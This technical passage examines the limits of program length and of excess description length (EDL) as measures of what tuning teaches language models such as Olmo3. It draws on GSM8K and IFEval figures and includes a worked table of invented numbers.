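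The study doesn't measure a task's complexity without a model, although the hypothesis is about tasks for which that complexity is high. The only simple upper bound comes from including the model in the program. Olmo3-7B takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 11 after ordinary file compression, so a program of about 11 gigabytes can score 67.6% on GSM8K, though a far shorter one might be enough. The randomly initialised Olmo3-7B failed on GSM8K, which suggests but doesn't prove that no short program would work. It reached 26.6% on IFEval, probably because a model can obey some rules, such as avoiding commas, without understanding the request.

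The definition also gives no cutoff for "superficial". Olmo3-7B needs 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, which is tiny next to the 24 terabytes of text in its pretraining but over 1,000 times the length of the program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Not counting Python libraries also matters for programs of a few hundred bytes. Changing the programming language shifts every length by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a program of several megabytes but could exceed the entire length of a very short one.

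Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. The researchers trained the mathematics adapters on a set of 395,000 examples, but only the adapters' weights count toward the length. For IFEval, a post-trained Olmo 3 reasoning model wrote ten responses to each of about 15,000 prompts, and the researchers kept the correct ones. This omission matters because Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose using program length to estimate how much easier a dangerous task becomes when a developer releases a model's weights. A 500-byte prompt that someone can write in a minute is a greater risk than a 500-byte adapter that takes months to find.

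### Counting only the information that generalises

Program length includes information that is useless on new questions. If the responses in a tuning set contain random serial numbers, the program has to store them all. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that excludes such bits, called excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L.

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode response *i* just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode a new response after training. The measure leaves out the bits needed to encode the prompts, which a self-contained program would also have to store.

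The invented figures below are for 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each answer costs the untrained model one bit.

| Case | Cost of the 1,000 answers | Cost of a new answer afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are coin flips | 1,000 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The model gradually learns a new rule | 400 bits | 0.1 bits | 300 bits |
| The model knows the rule and recognises it after ten examples | 10 bits | Almost 0 bits | About 10 bits |

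Accuracy ends up nearly the same in the last two cases, but EDL is 30 times higher when the model has to learn the rule. A real experiment would be harder to interpret, because a simple new rule can also take few bits to learn.

EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons should keep the method fixed. It also gives little weight to rare skills. If a rule applies to one question in 100, learning it reduces the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer by only a hundredth of the reduction on questions where the rule applies. Tuning may therefore have taught a model something rare but dangerous even when EDL is low.

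Learning a format can also distort the measure, because the first few responses in an unfamiliar layout take more bits to encode. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer, or putting all responses into one standard form. For school mathematics, the first option would mean counting the final number but not the phrase that introduces it. An experimenter could calculate EDL both ways, and the difference would give a rough estimate of how much of the absorbed information concerned presentation. With long solutions, though, counting only the final number could leave out some of what the model learned.
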